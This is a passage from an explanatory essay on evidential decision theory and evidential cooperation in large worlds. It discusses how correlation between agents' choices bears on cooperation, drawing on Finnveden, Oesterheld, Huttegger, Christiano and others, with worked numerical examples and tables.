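| Carol, who can influence her | sends $3 to Alice, who can influence him | 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 |

Alice helps Carol, who can influence her, rather than Bob, whom she can influence. She does this because her choice is evidence of what Bob will do. If she rewarded the person she can influence, that would be evidence that Bob will do likewise, and his money would go to Carol. Alice wants Bob to help the person who can influence him, which is Alice herself, so she follows the same rule. Bob and Carol reason in the same way, and everyone pays $1 and receives $3.

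Finnveden's general claim is that you have an evidential reason to help those who think they can influence you. You get help in return only if the chain of influence forms a circle or continues through infinitely many agents. The agents must also describe their acts by role, as "helping the one who can influence me", and know who thinks they can influence whom. We can assume this knowledge in a puzzle about three people, but agents who have never met would have to guess.

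### What is worth finding out

An influence of 0.5 might mean a 50% chance of complete influence and a 50% chance of none. Finnveden adds three more buttons, each costing $0.10. Button *a* reveals whether Alice's influence on Bob is complete or zero, *b* does the same for Bob's influence on Carol, and *c* for Carol's influence on Alice. Each person commits to a whole policy at the start.

| Alice's policy | She pays, on average | She receives because of her choice | Gain |
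|---|---|---|---|
| Send Carol the money without checking | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Check *a*, and send only if she can influence Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Check *c*, and send only if Carol can influence her | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Alice does better to check *c* than *a*, even though influencing Bob is her only reason to pay. Suppose she checks *a*, which tells her whether she can influence Bob. If Bob adopts the same policy, he checks whether he can influence Carol, and half the time he finds that he can't and keeps his money. If Alice checks *c* instead, Bob's version of the policy is to check whether Alice can influence him, so he pays in every case where she can. Alice therefore pays half as often and loses none of the money that depends on her choice.

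Alice has a reason to find out who can influence her, but none to find out whom she can influence unless the two are connected, a conclusion Finnveden calls "quite wild." In ordinary cases they are connected. For example, suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and their mutual influence is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. Sending is worthwhile only if this influence exceeds 1/3. If they both send without checking, each expects to lose $0.10. If they both check first and send only when the influence is 0.5, each expects to gain $0.25, so each should be willing to pay any amount less than that to check.

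### Whom should a successor serve?

Finnveden argues that a follower of EDT who could redesign herself, or hand over to a successor, would choose to have the successor act on her correlations rather than its own.

In his example, Alice and Bob each appoint a successor, and the successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. One candidate always defects. The other is updateless and follows EDT, and any two such agents will almost certainly make the same choice. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob appoints the updateless one. She also thinks her appointment is no evidence about Bob's, or about what either successor will do.

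An updateless successor would cooperate, because it would value cooperating at $4 (half of $10, minus $1) and defecting at about nothing. But Alice doesn't share the successors' correlation with each other, so she expects $5 from Bob's successor whichever candidate she appoints. The updateless candidate would spend $1 of her money, so she appoints the defector.

Finnveden suspects that this holds generally. The parent wants the successor to benefit the agents she was correlated with when she chose it, or more exactly the agents who could influence her then, and to keep investigating who they were. He distinguishes two quantities that are easy to confuse: *d*_A(B | A₂, *e*), the influence that Alice's successor has after seeing the evidence *e*, and *d*_A(B | A₁, *e*), the influence that Alice had at the start, re-estimated using *e*. Alice wants her successor to use the second.

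This limits when the updateless remedy works. If you follow EDT and commit before you reach the post office, you are still correlated with the other players and have a reason to include them. If you think of the remedy only after the postal worker has spoken, *C* is already close to 0, and by Finnveden's argument you have no reason to adopt a rule that makes you cooperate. Oesterheld thinks you should cooperate even then, because correct reasoning about decision theory would have made you updateless from the start. That is a reason to wish you had committed earlier, but it is less clear that EDT gives you a reason to act as though you had.

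### Evidence that preserves influence on average

Learning more doesn't always weaken the correlation. Button *a* changes Alice's influence on Bob from 0.5 to either 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is still 0.5. But the informant at the start of this section lowers *C* from 0.8 to 0.08 whatever the news is. The difference depends on whether your choice is evidence about what you will learn.

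Let *e* be something you might learn, and let *C*(*e*) and *C*(not *e*) be the correlation after you learn that it is true or false. If *e* is equally likely whether you cooperate or defect, then by the ordinary rules of probability

*C* = P(*e*) · *C*(*e*) + P(not *e*) · *C*(not *e*).

The evidence may raise or lower your estimate, but you can't expect in advance that it will do either. This holds for button *a*, because Alice's decision tells her nothing about what the button will show. It fails for the informant, because your decision is evidence about what you will hear. The probability of hearing "it will defect" is 0.108 if you cooperate and 0.892 if you defect. It fails for the same reason when you watch other people play, because your choice and theirs are evidence about the same general tendency.

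Knowing your own decision removes the correlation completely. If Alice estimates Carol's influence on her after taking account of her own choice, both probabilities in the formula are 1 or both are 0, so the influence is always 0. Anyone who reasoned like this would never help anybody. Finnveden therefore tells Alice to leave out her own act and whatever it causes, and he thinks she can safely use everything else.

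New information can remove the reason to cooperate without changing the correlation. Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of coming to power, and that each might promise to help the other if successful. Suppose helping costs $1 and is worth $10 to the person helped. Promising costs Alice $0.50 on average and brings her $5 × *C*, so it is worthwhile if the correlation *C* is above 0.1. Once she learns that she is the one in power, Bob has nothing to give her, even if they still think exactly alike.

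### If the agents can predict each other

Finnveden's results depend on the assumption that Alice's choice is no evidence about anything Bob observes, apart from Bob's own choice and its effects. He calls this the "no prediction" assumption, and it excludes reciprocity, in which Bob cooperates because he predicts that Alice will. Finnveden's first circle breaks this assumption, since each player sees a neighbour's act, but he uses it only to show how one-way influence can arise. He also assumes that the agents' decisions are correlated only because they may be following similar algorithms.

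Without it, some of the conclusions probably fail. In Newcomb's problem, you would want to know how good the predictor is, but that is a fact about your own influence, which Alice had no reason to investigate. The argument about successors changes too. Finnveden thinks that if Alice and Bob could each see which successor the other had appointed, it would be much better to appoint the updateless one, because Bob's successor could respond to what it saw.

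A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* noticed the same contrast. Agents who trade by predicting each other want to learn a lot about their partners and check that they are cooperating, while learning a lot seems to be bad for agents who rely on correlation alone. The commenter suspected that this was because they learn different kinds of things, but couldn't say exactly what the difference was. Finnveden's condition partly explains it. Finding out which algorithm your partner uses doesn't change your influence on average, as long as your choice gives you no evidence about what you will find. Finding out what your partner has decided removes the influence that comes from similarity, but if your partner decided by predicting you, that decision can be exactly what you need to check.

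## Does reasoning explicitly about decision theory separate an agent from others?

Reasoning explicitly about decision theory usually makes your decisions less correlated with those of people who don't reason that way, and it can make them more correlated with those of people who do. If you cooperate because you have thought about correlated decisions, your choice is evidence about what others who have had the same thought will do, but only weak evidence about people who have never encountered the argument or have rejected it.

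This follows from the rule, illustrated earlier by Anna's bandage, that doing something only for a certain reason is no evidence of what others will do if they don't know or care about that reason. Oesterheld applies the rule to superrationality, Hofstadter's name for cooperating because agents who reason alike will make the same choice. Suppose you play the donation game against 19 people who routinely make fun of superrationality. If you cooperate for superrational reasons, you give up $5 without gaining any reason to expect them to cooperate.

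A few believers among the 19 would change the answer. You need to expect more than 2.5 extra cooperators, so if *C* is 0.8 with each believer and 0 with each mocker, it takes at least four believers.

You may still be correlated with the mockers in other ways. Suppose that you and a stranger would each cooperate or defect on instinct, and that *C* is 0.3 because you had similar upbringings. If you follow an argument instead of your instinct, and the stranger has never heard the argument, *C* falls to 0. If you think there is a 60% chance that you will follow the argument and a 40% chance that you will follow your instinct, and you can't tell which you are following, *C* is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

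The result also depends on how you describe your reason. The mockers reject "our decisions are correlated, so I should cooperate", but they may accept "people in the same position should help each other". Oesterheld compares this difficulty to one in Kant's ethics. Kant held that you should act only on a maxim, or rule, that you could will everyone to follow, but nobody has a precise method for finding the maxim behind an act.

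### Chewing gum and the tickle defence

The same point about reasons appears in an old defence of EDT. Critics of EDT say that it leads people to avoid harmless acts merely because those acts are bad signs. Oesterheld discusses an example from Yudkowsky, in which a gene called CGTA makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum actually protects against the abscesses, as these death rates show:

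| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% | 11% |

You are better off chewing whether or not you have the gene. But suppose 95% of chewers have the gene and 5% of other people do. Then about 85% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with about 15% of non-chewers. If you treat your choice as a random draw from these groups, chewing is strong evidence that you will die of an abscess, and EDT seems to imply that you should stop.

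The "tickle defence" is that you can usually notice whatever the gene does to you before you act. The gene presumably makes people chew by giving them a craving. Suppose you are 90% likely to have the gene if you feel the craving and 10% likely if you don't. If you feel it, your risk is about 81% if you chew and 90% if you don't. If you don't feel it, your risk is about 16% if you chew and 20% if you don't. Once you know whether you have the craving, your choice gives you no further evidence about the gene, so EDT recommends chewing in both cases.

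Oesterheld gives a version that depends on your reasoning instead of a craving. The people in the study presumably didn't know that gum protects against abscesses, so they chewed because they felt like it. If you refuse gum because you have read the study and applied EDT, your refusal has a cause that theirs lacked, and it isn't evidence about whether the gene would have made you want gum. He compares this to a wet lawn in a place where it rains on 20% of days and a sprinkler runs on half of all days, chosen at random. Seeing the wet lawn raises the probability of rain to a third. Learning that the sprinkler ran returns it to 20%, because the sprinkler already explains the wet grass. Likewise, your reasoning already explains why you refused the gum.

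In the smoking lesion case, the defence assumes that the gene works through your desires and that you know what those desires are. Ahmed endorses the defence in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, and *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a critique of his chapter on such cases, examines both assumptions. Against the first assumption, Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed answers that you then have a choice only about whether to try to smoke, and trying is no evidence of the gene. The critique accepts this answer but questions whether a rational person must know her own desires. She only has to choose the act that is best given her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do that without being able to report them.

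Ahmed also has an argument that doesn't require full self-knowledge. Suppose you know that if you refrain from smoking, you will do so because smoking would be bad news. You then learn from refraining only that you are inclined to follow EDT, which is no evidence about the gene. This is close to Oesterheld's point about the sprinkler, and it applies to cooperation too. If you cooperate only because cooperating would be good news, you learn only that you follow EDT, which is evidence about other followers of EDT but not about the mockers.

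### Does knowing your own reasons separate you from a near-copy?

Eells argued that a choice in Newcomb's problem adds no evidence once you know your own beliefs and desires, and his argument might seem to apply to near-copies as well. Philosophers call this self-knowledge a "metatickle", because it takes the place of a literal craving. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who developed EDT, applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. He thought that by the time you finish deliberating and know which act you prefer, you know nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as you will after you act. Your act then adds almost no evidence, so you should defect.

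*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) studies whether deliberation would end that way. The main obstacle is a result by Brian Skyrms, who treated deliberation as gradually becoming more confident that you will choose whichever act currently looks better. Skyrms assumed that the correlation disappears as you become certain of your choice.

His result is easy to reproduce in the wormhole game, where EDT recommends cooperating if *C* is above 0.5. Suppose, for example, that *C* = 3.6*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is your probability of cooperating. *C* is then 0.9 when *x* = 0.5 and falls to 0 as you become certain either way. At *x* = 0.5 cooperating looks better, so you become more confident that you will cooperate. At *x* = 5/6, *C* has fallen to 0.5 and the two acts look equally good. If you became any more confident, defecting would look better and your confidence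 would fall again, so you stay five-sixths sure of cooperating and, in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". You become certain of defecting only if you start with less than a one in six chance of cooperating.

Huttegger objects that a careful deliberator wouldn't stop just because two acts look equally good, since she may have more to learn about her own inclinations. In his model, the correlation keeps falling as long as she thinks, even during a tie. In the wormhole game, *C* would then fall below 0.5 at the point where Skyrms's deliberator got stuck, and defecting would start to look better. Huttegger shows that in Newcomb's problem such a deliberator may lean towards taking one box at first, but she ends up certain that she will take both.

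Huttegger doesn't think this always happens. The correlation survives if the deliberator can't access some of the evidence, as when she believes the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides. Huttegger says such an agent doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", which he defines as choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, desires and a decision rule she thinks correct. Lewis made a related point against Eells. He accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent who knows her own mind, but he wanted decision theory to advise people whose self-knowledge is incomplete, and they can still face Newcomb's problem.

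Near-copies present a further difficulty because your correlation with them comes from your reasoning, not from a craving you can notice before you decide. You can't observe the outcome of your reasoning until you have reasoned, and by then you have more or less decided. Oesterheld calls the correlation between similar agents logical, because your cooperating implies that anyone running your procedure on your inputs cooperates too. In the gum case, by contrast, the gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses. He notes that only logical correlations count in some theories, including Wolfgang Spohn's version of CDT and timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. An agent following either would chew the gum and also cooperate with a copy.

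The metatickle is of limited use against an exact copy. However well you know your beliefs and desires, the copy shares them and will act on them as you do. Your choice is therefore evidence about the copy's choice unless you already know what your procedure will choose given those beliefs and desires. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* makes a similar objection to Ahmed's suggestion that a smoker learns about her desires by deliberating. Even if she is fairly confident that she will smoke, smoking is still bad news. It stops being bad news only once she is certain, and by then she has already made up her mind.

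So self-knowledge removes the part of the correlation that comes from moods, tastes and habits you can notice in yourself, but it removes the part that comes from shared reasoning only to the extent that you can predict your conclusion before you reach it. If you and a near-copy both deliberated as in Huttegger's model, you would both defect. An observer who saw your choice could still predict your near-copy's, even though neither of you had treated your own choice as evidence.

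### Defecting at the last minute

Even if you accept all this and conclude that you and your near-copy will both cooperate, you may then think that you could get 5 by defecting, since your near-copy is going to cooperate.

Fourny (2017) describes a superrational player as one who reasons only about the diagonal of the payoff table, where both players do the same thing and each gets 3 for cooperating or 1 for defecting. The last-minute thought of defecting moves you off the diagonal, to an outcome you excluded when you decided to cooperate. The temptation is strong even for people who understand the argument. Fourny recounts that the mathematics writer Martin Gardner compared Hofstadter's 20-player game to Newcomb's problem and then defected, "with a sign of regret".

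As with the red hat excuse, your near-copy is likely to have the same thought, and to act on it if you do. The thought requires only the payoff table and confidence that the other player will cooperate. You were confident that your near-copy would cooperate because you were going to cooperate, so you can't keep that confidence after you change your mind.

The thought does earn you more if you have an opportunity that the others lack. Suppose that 20 near-copies have each written "cooperate" on a postcard in the donation game. A clerk posts 19 of the cards, then offers the remaining player, picked at random, a chance to change her answer. If you are that player, changing your answer is evidence of what the others would have done with the same offer, but they never get it. Because their cards are already in the post, *C* is close to 0, and you get $43 by defecting instead of $38. If the clerk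 had made the offer to everybody, you would all have defected and got $5 each.

You would still have been better off with a firm policy of refusing the offer. Before you know whom the clerk will pick, a shared policy of accepting gives the lucky player $43 and the other 19 players $36 each, an average of $36.35. A shared policy of refusing gives everyone $38. An updateless agent therefore still refuses, while an agent who acts on what she now knows switches to accepting.

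Your partner may also have no last-minute thoughts because she never reconsiders anything. If she follows a simple rule of being kind to people like herself, she will cooperate even when a last-minute thought leads you to defect. But your choice became weak evidence about hers once you began to weigh arguments she doesn't consider, so there was little correlation left for the last-minute thought to remove.

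### Becoming someone who does the opposite

A more ambitious plan is to change how you decide so that you reliably do the opposite of what others do. Oesterheld thinks you gain nothing by this, even though your defecting would then be evidence that they cooperate.

To do the opposite of the others, you would have to find out what they do, which seems difficult. You would also have to cooperate whenever they defect. If you defected whatever they did, your choice wouldn't depend on theirs, so you wouldn't be correlated with them.

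The plan also rests on a mistake about what changing yourself would achieve. Once you adopt a new procedure, it determines your choice. Oesterheld compares the plan to committing to say the 100th digit of π and then saying "6" to make the digit a 6. You can't do that, because the commitment determines what you say. Likewise, if you commit to doing the opposite of what everyone else does, you can't then choose to defect in order to make them cooperate.

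Oesterheld considers two agents who might be tempted to adopt a peculiar decision procedure in order to exploit others. The first isn't correlated with the others, so she can defect without adopting the procedure. The second is positively correlated with them, so if she changes herself to exploit them, they probably change themselves too, and she should expect more defection than if she had cooperated.

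Oesterheld finds it implausible that you should generally expect a negative correlation between your decision and other agents' decisions. If you think that 0.1% of the agents who have considered the matter cooperate, and then learn that a randomly chosen one of them does, you would naturally raise your estimate slightly. A negative correlation would require you to lower it. A few eccentric agents may reason as you do and then do the opposite, but he doubts that evolution would produce many of them.

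There is also a mathematical limit on negative correlation. If Alice always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob always does the opposite of Carol, then Alice and Carol always do the same thing. In a large group, the average correlation can be only slightly negative. Suppose you know that exactly 10 of 20 players will cooperate, but not which ones. If you cooperate, each other player has a 9/19 chance of cooperating, and if you defect, a 10/19 chance, so *C* is −1/19 with each. Your cooperating therefore lowers the expected number of cooperators among the other 19 by one. If all 20 players were exact copies, it would raise that number by 19. Oesterheld derives a limit of this kind for groups of any size and tentatively concludes that positive correlations deserve more weight than negative ones when you don't know which you have. His argument assumes that you have no special reason to think your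 correlation with the others is far below the average.

### Is it enough that you both accept the argument?

If reasoning explicitly about decision theory makes your decisions less correlated with those of people who reject superrationality, it might also make them more correlated with those of everyone who accepts it. Two readers of Oesterheld disagreed about this on the Effective Altruism Forum.

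The sceptic thought that only a very small fraction of people who accept superrationality decide similarly enough for their acts to be correlated. A defender of ECL replied that the correlation follows from what such people are trying to do. They want to compromise with each other, so each tries to infer what everyone wants, works out the resulting compromise and does what it requires in her circumstances. Their acts may look very different, but their aims will agree to the extent that they have inferred each other's wishes correctly. The defender would therefore cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with anyone who thinks superrationality is right.

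The sceptic answered that they fully accepted superrationality but would still defect against the defender, because the two weren't correlated. The sceptic saw this as proof that a shared belief in superrationality is insufficient.

This works as a reply to the claim that acceptance is enough. The sceptic is like Buhler's Arif, who followed EDT but defected because he doubted that his decision was correlated with John's. The defender responded by narrowing the group to "superrational cooperators", who know the argument and also want the gains from cooperating. Someone might know the argument but follow CDT, or have values so local that distant partners have nothing to offer them.

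The claim still fails if it is restricted to cooperators. If a "cooperator" is someone who cooperates with everyone who accepts superrationality, she will cooperate whatever you do, so *C* with her is 0 and you can exploit her, as the sceptic proposed to. If a cooperator is only someone who wants the gains from cooperating, the sceptic may be one and still defect. Oesterheld's terminology obscures this because he uses "superrational" in two ways. He applies it to an agent whose decision correlates with yours, which makes the claim true by definition, and also to groups whose members decide in similar ways and take the argument into account.

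The defender had a better argument against the sceptic's plan to exploit people. To profit, the sceptic must defect while being the sort of person others expect to cooperate. But defecting is evidence that the sceptic isn't that sort of person, and that others will have realized this. The defender concluded that the best policy is to be a simple and obvious cooperator. This is a good reason not to make clever exceptions with partners who can judge your character. With partners who can't, it is a good reason only if your making an exception is evidence that they are making exceptions too, and the original question was whether it is.

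### Will good reasoners converge?

The case for a strong correlation among people who reason explicitly goes back to Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*. The column describes a 20-player prisoner's dilemma that Hofstadter set his friends and colleagues, in a letter asking each of them to cooperate or defect. Hofstadter thought that a recipient who reasons her way to cooperating can expect the rest to do so, because "reasoning is universal, at least among rational thinkers". He called this a statement of faith. (Most of the recipients defected.)

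On this view, the players' choices are correlated because they think about the same problem, like schoolchildren who each divide 507 by 13. If you decided on a whim, you could infer nothing about their choices from yours. The argument depends on one choice being more rational than the other, and Oesterheld thinks the two are unlikely to be exactly equal. *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a commentary on the column, describes Hofstadter's core insight as the idea that people have decision routines grounded in physics and can reason about these routines, including how similar other people's are to their own.

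Supporters of ECL have extended the argument to agents whose way of reasoning is unknown. If there is one objectively correct way of reasoning, they expect good reasoners to converge on it. If there isn't, they still expect some convergence, because successful agents tend to reason in similarly effective ways. They also expect some of these agents to see why they should cooperate with a twin, then consider less similar partners, and arrive at something like ECL. They acknowledge that this is contested.

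Agents who converged on the same decision theory would make matching choices, but they wouldn't necessarily cooperate. If CDT is correct, the best reasoners will all defect. Your attraction to EDT would then be a sign that you hadn't yet reached their view, and your cooperating would be evidence about other people who had made the same mistake.

The argument from winning depends on which games the successful agents have been playing. Agents who often meet near-copies do well by cooperating with them, while those who mostly meet unrelated strangers in one-shot games do better by defecting. If agents succeeded mostly through repeated dealings and reputation, they may have learned to cooperate for reasons that don't apply when they can neither observe each other nor meet again. So selection could make agents alike in many ways but not in how they treat correlated decisions. The argument from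 correctness is stronger on this point because it covers problems nobody has faced, but it works only if decision theory has a right answer and agents can find it.

### Gains and losses among a hundred agents

Explicit reasoning can therefore strengthen some correlations and weaken others. Suppose you and 100 other agents all go by instinct, and *C* is 0.3 between you and each of them. Then you and 10 of the others think the problem through. *C* rises to 0.8 between you and each of those 10, and falls to 0 between you and each of the 90 who still go by instinct.

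| How you decide | *C* with each of the 90 | *C* with each of the 10 | Extra cooperators to expect if you cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By instinct | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30 |
| By explicit reasoning | 0 | 0.8 | 8 |

Suppose each cooperator is worth $2 to you. If cooperating costs $5, you need more than 2.5 extra cooperators, and EDT recommends cooperating both before and after you have thought about the decision. If it costs $20, you need more than 10, and EDT recommends cooperating before you have thought about it but not afterwards. At least 38 of the 100 would have to reason as you do for the number of extra cooperators to be as high as it was under instinct.

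But you may gain from explicit reasoning if you play the others one at a time. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and each choice equally likely, EDT recommends cooperating only if *C* is above 3/7. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore too weak to justify cooperating with anybody, but 0.8 is enough with each of the 10, if you can tell who they are.

It is also hard to use the 30 extra cooperators as a reason to cooperate. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* notes that "my decision is correlated with theirs, so I should cooperate" already depends on complicated recursive reasoning, because you need grounds for believing in the correlation. If you cooperate because you expect 30 extra cooperators, you are acting on an argument that 90 of the agents haven't considered, so you should no longer expect 30. The choice of someone who cooperates out of decency is better evidence about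 those 90 than yours is, even though she has never calculated *C* and wouldn't cooperate because of it.

The drop to 0 is an extreme assumption. How convincing you find the argument for cooperating may depend on your sense of fairness, which you share with many people who have never heard the argument. If this shared sense of fairness kept *C* at 0.1 with each of the 90, you would expect 9 extra cooperators among them and 8 among the others, for a total of 17. That would be enough for EDT to recommend cooperating even at a cost of $20.

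## Can weak correlations still guide action when there are very many agents?

Weak correlations can guide action in a large population because a follower of EDT adds them up. If *C* is 0.01 with a single stranger, you have almost no reason to cooperate, but if it is 0.01 with each of a billion strangers, you should expect ten million more of them to cooperate if you cooperate than if you defect. But some of those strangers share your values. If you give up resources for other people's aims, that is evidence that the strangers who share your values are doing so too, which leaves fewer resources for your own aims. In a large enough population, the overall strength of the correlation cancels out, so the decision depends on how much more strongly you are correlated with agents who share your values than with agents who don't.

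In the donation game, the average *C* needed to justify donating falls as the number of players grows. With only one other player, you would give up $5 for the chance of receiving $2, so you would lose money even against an exact copy. With 19 others, the threshold is 5/38, or about 0.13, as before. With a thousand others it is 0.0025, and with a million it is 0.0000025.

Oesterheld uses this point to answer the objection that real agents are rarely near-copies. Suppose that 99.99% of agents aren't correlated with you at all, perhaps because they have never heard of superrationality. If the remaining agents number a billion, and your cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect ten million more agents to cooperate. You still gain overall, even though the uncorrelated agents benefit from your cooperation without giving anything back.

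Oesterheld thinks this usually isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, though it may sound like one, because the payoff doesn't depend on a single unlikely event. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises you a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over your wallet. Here, if each of the billion agents has an independent 1% chance of matching you, the number who do will almost certainly be within about 10,000 of ten million.

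If there were instead a 1% chance that all billion match you and a 99% chance that none do, the expected number would be the same, but you would probably get nothing. Real uncertainty is partly like this, because whether agents who merely resemble each other are correlated at all is a single question with the same answer for everyone. Oesterheld makes an exception for people who doubt such underlying assumptions. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* adds that agents who reason alike tend to be biased in the same direction, so their mistakes won't average out either.

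### Cooperating across a large universe

Oesterheld doesn't expect these calculations to matter much on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. ECL applies them to a universe that may be far larger than the part we can observe, and perhaps infinite. Such a universe would contain very many agents who could never meet us, and some would think about such decisions much as we do.

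You can use your part of the universe to promote what those agents value, and they can do the same for you in theirs, even though you can't send them anything. This helps you only if you care about what happens in places you will never see, so someone who wants only to survive gains nothing from ECL, however large the universe is.

In Oesterheld's example, you want only to reduce suffering, and your world has little of it left. You could use your resources to achieve 1 more unit of what you want, or to create a flourishing society that is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about other things too. One of those agents cares mainly about art and interesting things. Her world already has plenty of both, but it also has a great deal of suffering that she could relieve with few resources. You each gain very little if you both serve only your own values. But if the two of you reason alike,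 your decision to help her is evidence that she helps you too.

Gains this large aren't guaranteed, because an agent's surroundings may have shaped its values. If so, it may be better able to serve those values than other agents' values.

### Why the level of correlation cancels out

Chi and Aldred illustrate ECL with a model of a million agents. You and 9,999 others have the same values, and the remaining 990,000 have values you are indifferent to. An agent who defects produces $1 worth of what it values. An agent who cooperates produces $3 worth of value and divides it equally among all million agents. The agents who share your values make up 1% of the total, so together they receive $0.03 from each cooperator.

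Chi and Aldred suppose that *C* is 0.002 between you and each agent who shares your values, and 0.001 between you and each of the others. Your choice is therefore evidence that about 20 more agents who share your values and 990 more who don't do the same.

| Who produces it | Value to you if you defect | Value to you if you cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| You | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Extra agents who share your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
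| Extra agents who don't | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | about $21 | about $30 |

So you should cooperate. Whichever act you choose, nearly all the value comes from other agents, and the $20 you forgo through agents who share your values is a much larger cost than your own dollar.

Such weak correlations favour defecting in a small population, because your own dollar then makes up most of the total. Many people's first reaction is that they must always favour defecting, but this need not be true in a large population. The next table varies the model's size and correlations while keeping its proportions the same.

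| Agents | *C* with those who share your values | *C* with the others | Defecting | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.002 | 0.001 | $21.00 | $30.33 |
| 1 million | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | $3.00 | $3.06 |
| 1 million | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | $1.20 | $0.33 |
| 100 million | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | $21.00 | $30.33 |

Reducing both correlations by a factor of 100 makes defecting better, but making the population 100 times larger exactly offsets this. Once your own dollar is negligible, halving every correlation halves the value of both acts, so the better choice stays the same.

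Changing only one of the correlations does affect the choice. If *C* stays at 0.002 with agents who share your values, cooperating is better until *C* with the others falls to about 0.00069. At that break-even point, the first correlation is about 2.9 times the second. As the population grows without limit, the effect of your own dollar becomes negligible and the break-even ratio approaches 3.06.

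If cooperating produces *g* times as much value as defecting, you should cooperate when your correlation with agents who share your values is less than *g* times your average correlation with everyone. Here, cooperators produce three times as much as defectors, so the threshold for the ratio of these two correlations is close to 3.

### Christiano's condition for many players

Christiano reaches the same result from the wormhole game, in which cooperating carries a 1% risk of death and defecting imposes a 2% risk on the other player. Suppose pairs of civilizations play this game across a very large universe. Every player has some correlation *C* with you, and you care about each player's survival to some degree *K*, where *K* is 1 for your own.

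If you cooperate, the fraction of all players who cooperate rises by the mean of *C*. Each extra cooperator spares an opponent a 2% risk. The opponents are a random selection of players, so you value their survival at the mean of *K*, and the benefit is

2% × mean(*C*) × mean(*K*).

The cost is that the extra cooperators each take on a 1% risk. They aren't a random selection, because players who are strongly correlated with you are overrepresented among them. The cost is therefore

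1% × mean(*C* × *K*).

You should cooperate if the benefit exceeds the cost, which means

mean(*C* × *K*) < 2 × mean(*C*) × mean(*K*).

Multiplying every *C* or every *K* by the same number changes both sides equally. If *C* and *K* are unrelated, the left side equals mean(*C*) × mean(*K*) and the condition always holds. The condition fails when the players whose decisions are most like yours are also the ones you care about most.

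If you care fully about a fraction *s* of the players and not at all about the rest, the condition is that your correlation with the players you care about is less than 2(1 − *s*)/(1 − 2*s*) times your correlation with the others. In Chi and Aldred's model, the limit is 3(1 − *s*)/(1 − 3*s*).

| Fraction you care about (*s*) | Highest ratio if cooperating does twice as much good | Highest ratio if it does three times as much good |
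|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.00 | 3.01 |
| 1% | 2.02 | 3.06 |
| 10% | 2.25 | 3.86 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 |
| 40% | 6 | no limit |

For a small group, the limit is about 2. It rises as the group grows because more of what cooperators give goes to agents you care about. In Chi and Aldred's model, once a third of the agents share your values, each $3 gift provides at least $1 for those values, and you would cooperate even without any correlation.

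A little concern for strangers relaxes the condition a lot. If you care fully about 1% of the players and a tenth as much about everyone else, the highest acceptable ratio rises from 2 to about 15, because most of your total concern now goes to strangers.

Christiano concludes that impartial players, who care mostly about people other than themselves, may have a strong reason to cooperate even if their values differ. Selfish players have a much weaker reason. If you care only about observers almost identical to you, *C* might be 0.9 with them and 0.001 with everyone else, a ratio of 900. Christiano considers the calculation rough and acknowledges that the whole picture may be wrong.

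### From a threshold to an exchange rate

Values can also overlap partially. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, compares helping your own values by *x* units with helping a randomly chosen civilization's values by 1 unit. If your values overlap with another civilization's to an average degree *f*, then without ECL you should help your own when *x* is above *f*. With ECL the threshold becomes

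*f* + *r*(1 − *f*),

where *r* is your average correlation with civilizations to the extent that they don't share your values, divided by your average correlation with them to the extent that they do. If *r* is 1, you should count a unit for a random civilization as highly as a unit for yourself. If *r* is 0, ECL changes nothing.

Finnveden guesses that *f* is about 18%. He gives a one in three chance that his considered values will turn out fairly simple, and supposes that a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would then share them. If his values aren't simple, he expects to value benefits to other civilizations a tenth as much as benefits to his own. He feels "pretty clueless" about *r* and puts it at 1/3. ECL then raises the threshold from 0.18 to about 0.45, so he should help a random civilization if he can help it at least 2.2 times as much as his own. Without ECL,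 he would need to help it at least 5.6 times as much.

He calls his numbers "terrible" and suspects that, after further thought, he would conclude that helping other civilizations is between 1.5 and 10 times as important as it would be without ECL. He also assumes that the other civilizations face a similar choice with a similar *x*, an assumption he considers a bit shaky. But he doesn't have to estimate how many civilizations are uncorrelated with him, because they drop out of the calculation.

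Agents in a real universe would have more than two options and wouldn't know exactly what the others wanted. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) therefore treats ECL as a bargaining problem in which agents need to settle on a compromise while uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. One proof in the paper constructs beliefs that can give agents reason to keep to a compromise. An agent who departs from it takes her departure as evidence that the others are following a different plan, which leaves her no better off. Beliefs like these could support many different compromises, so the agents also need a way to select the same one.

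### Do agents who decide alike also want the same things?

The main objection to ECL is that whatever makes agents decide alike may also give them similar values. Your decisions would then correlate much more strongly with those of agents who share your values than with those of agents who don't. A larger population wouldn't weaken this objection, because both groups would grow together.

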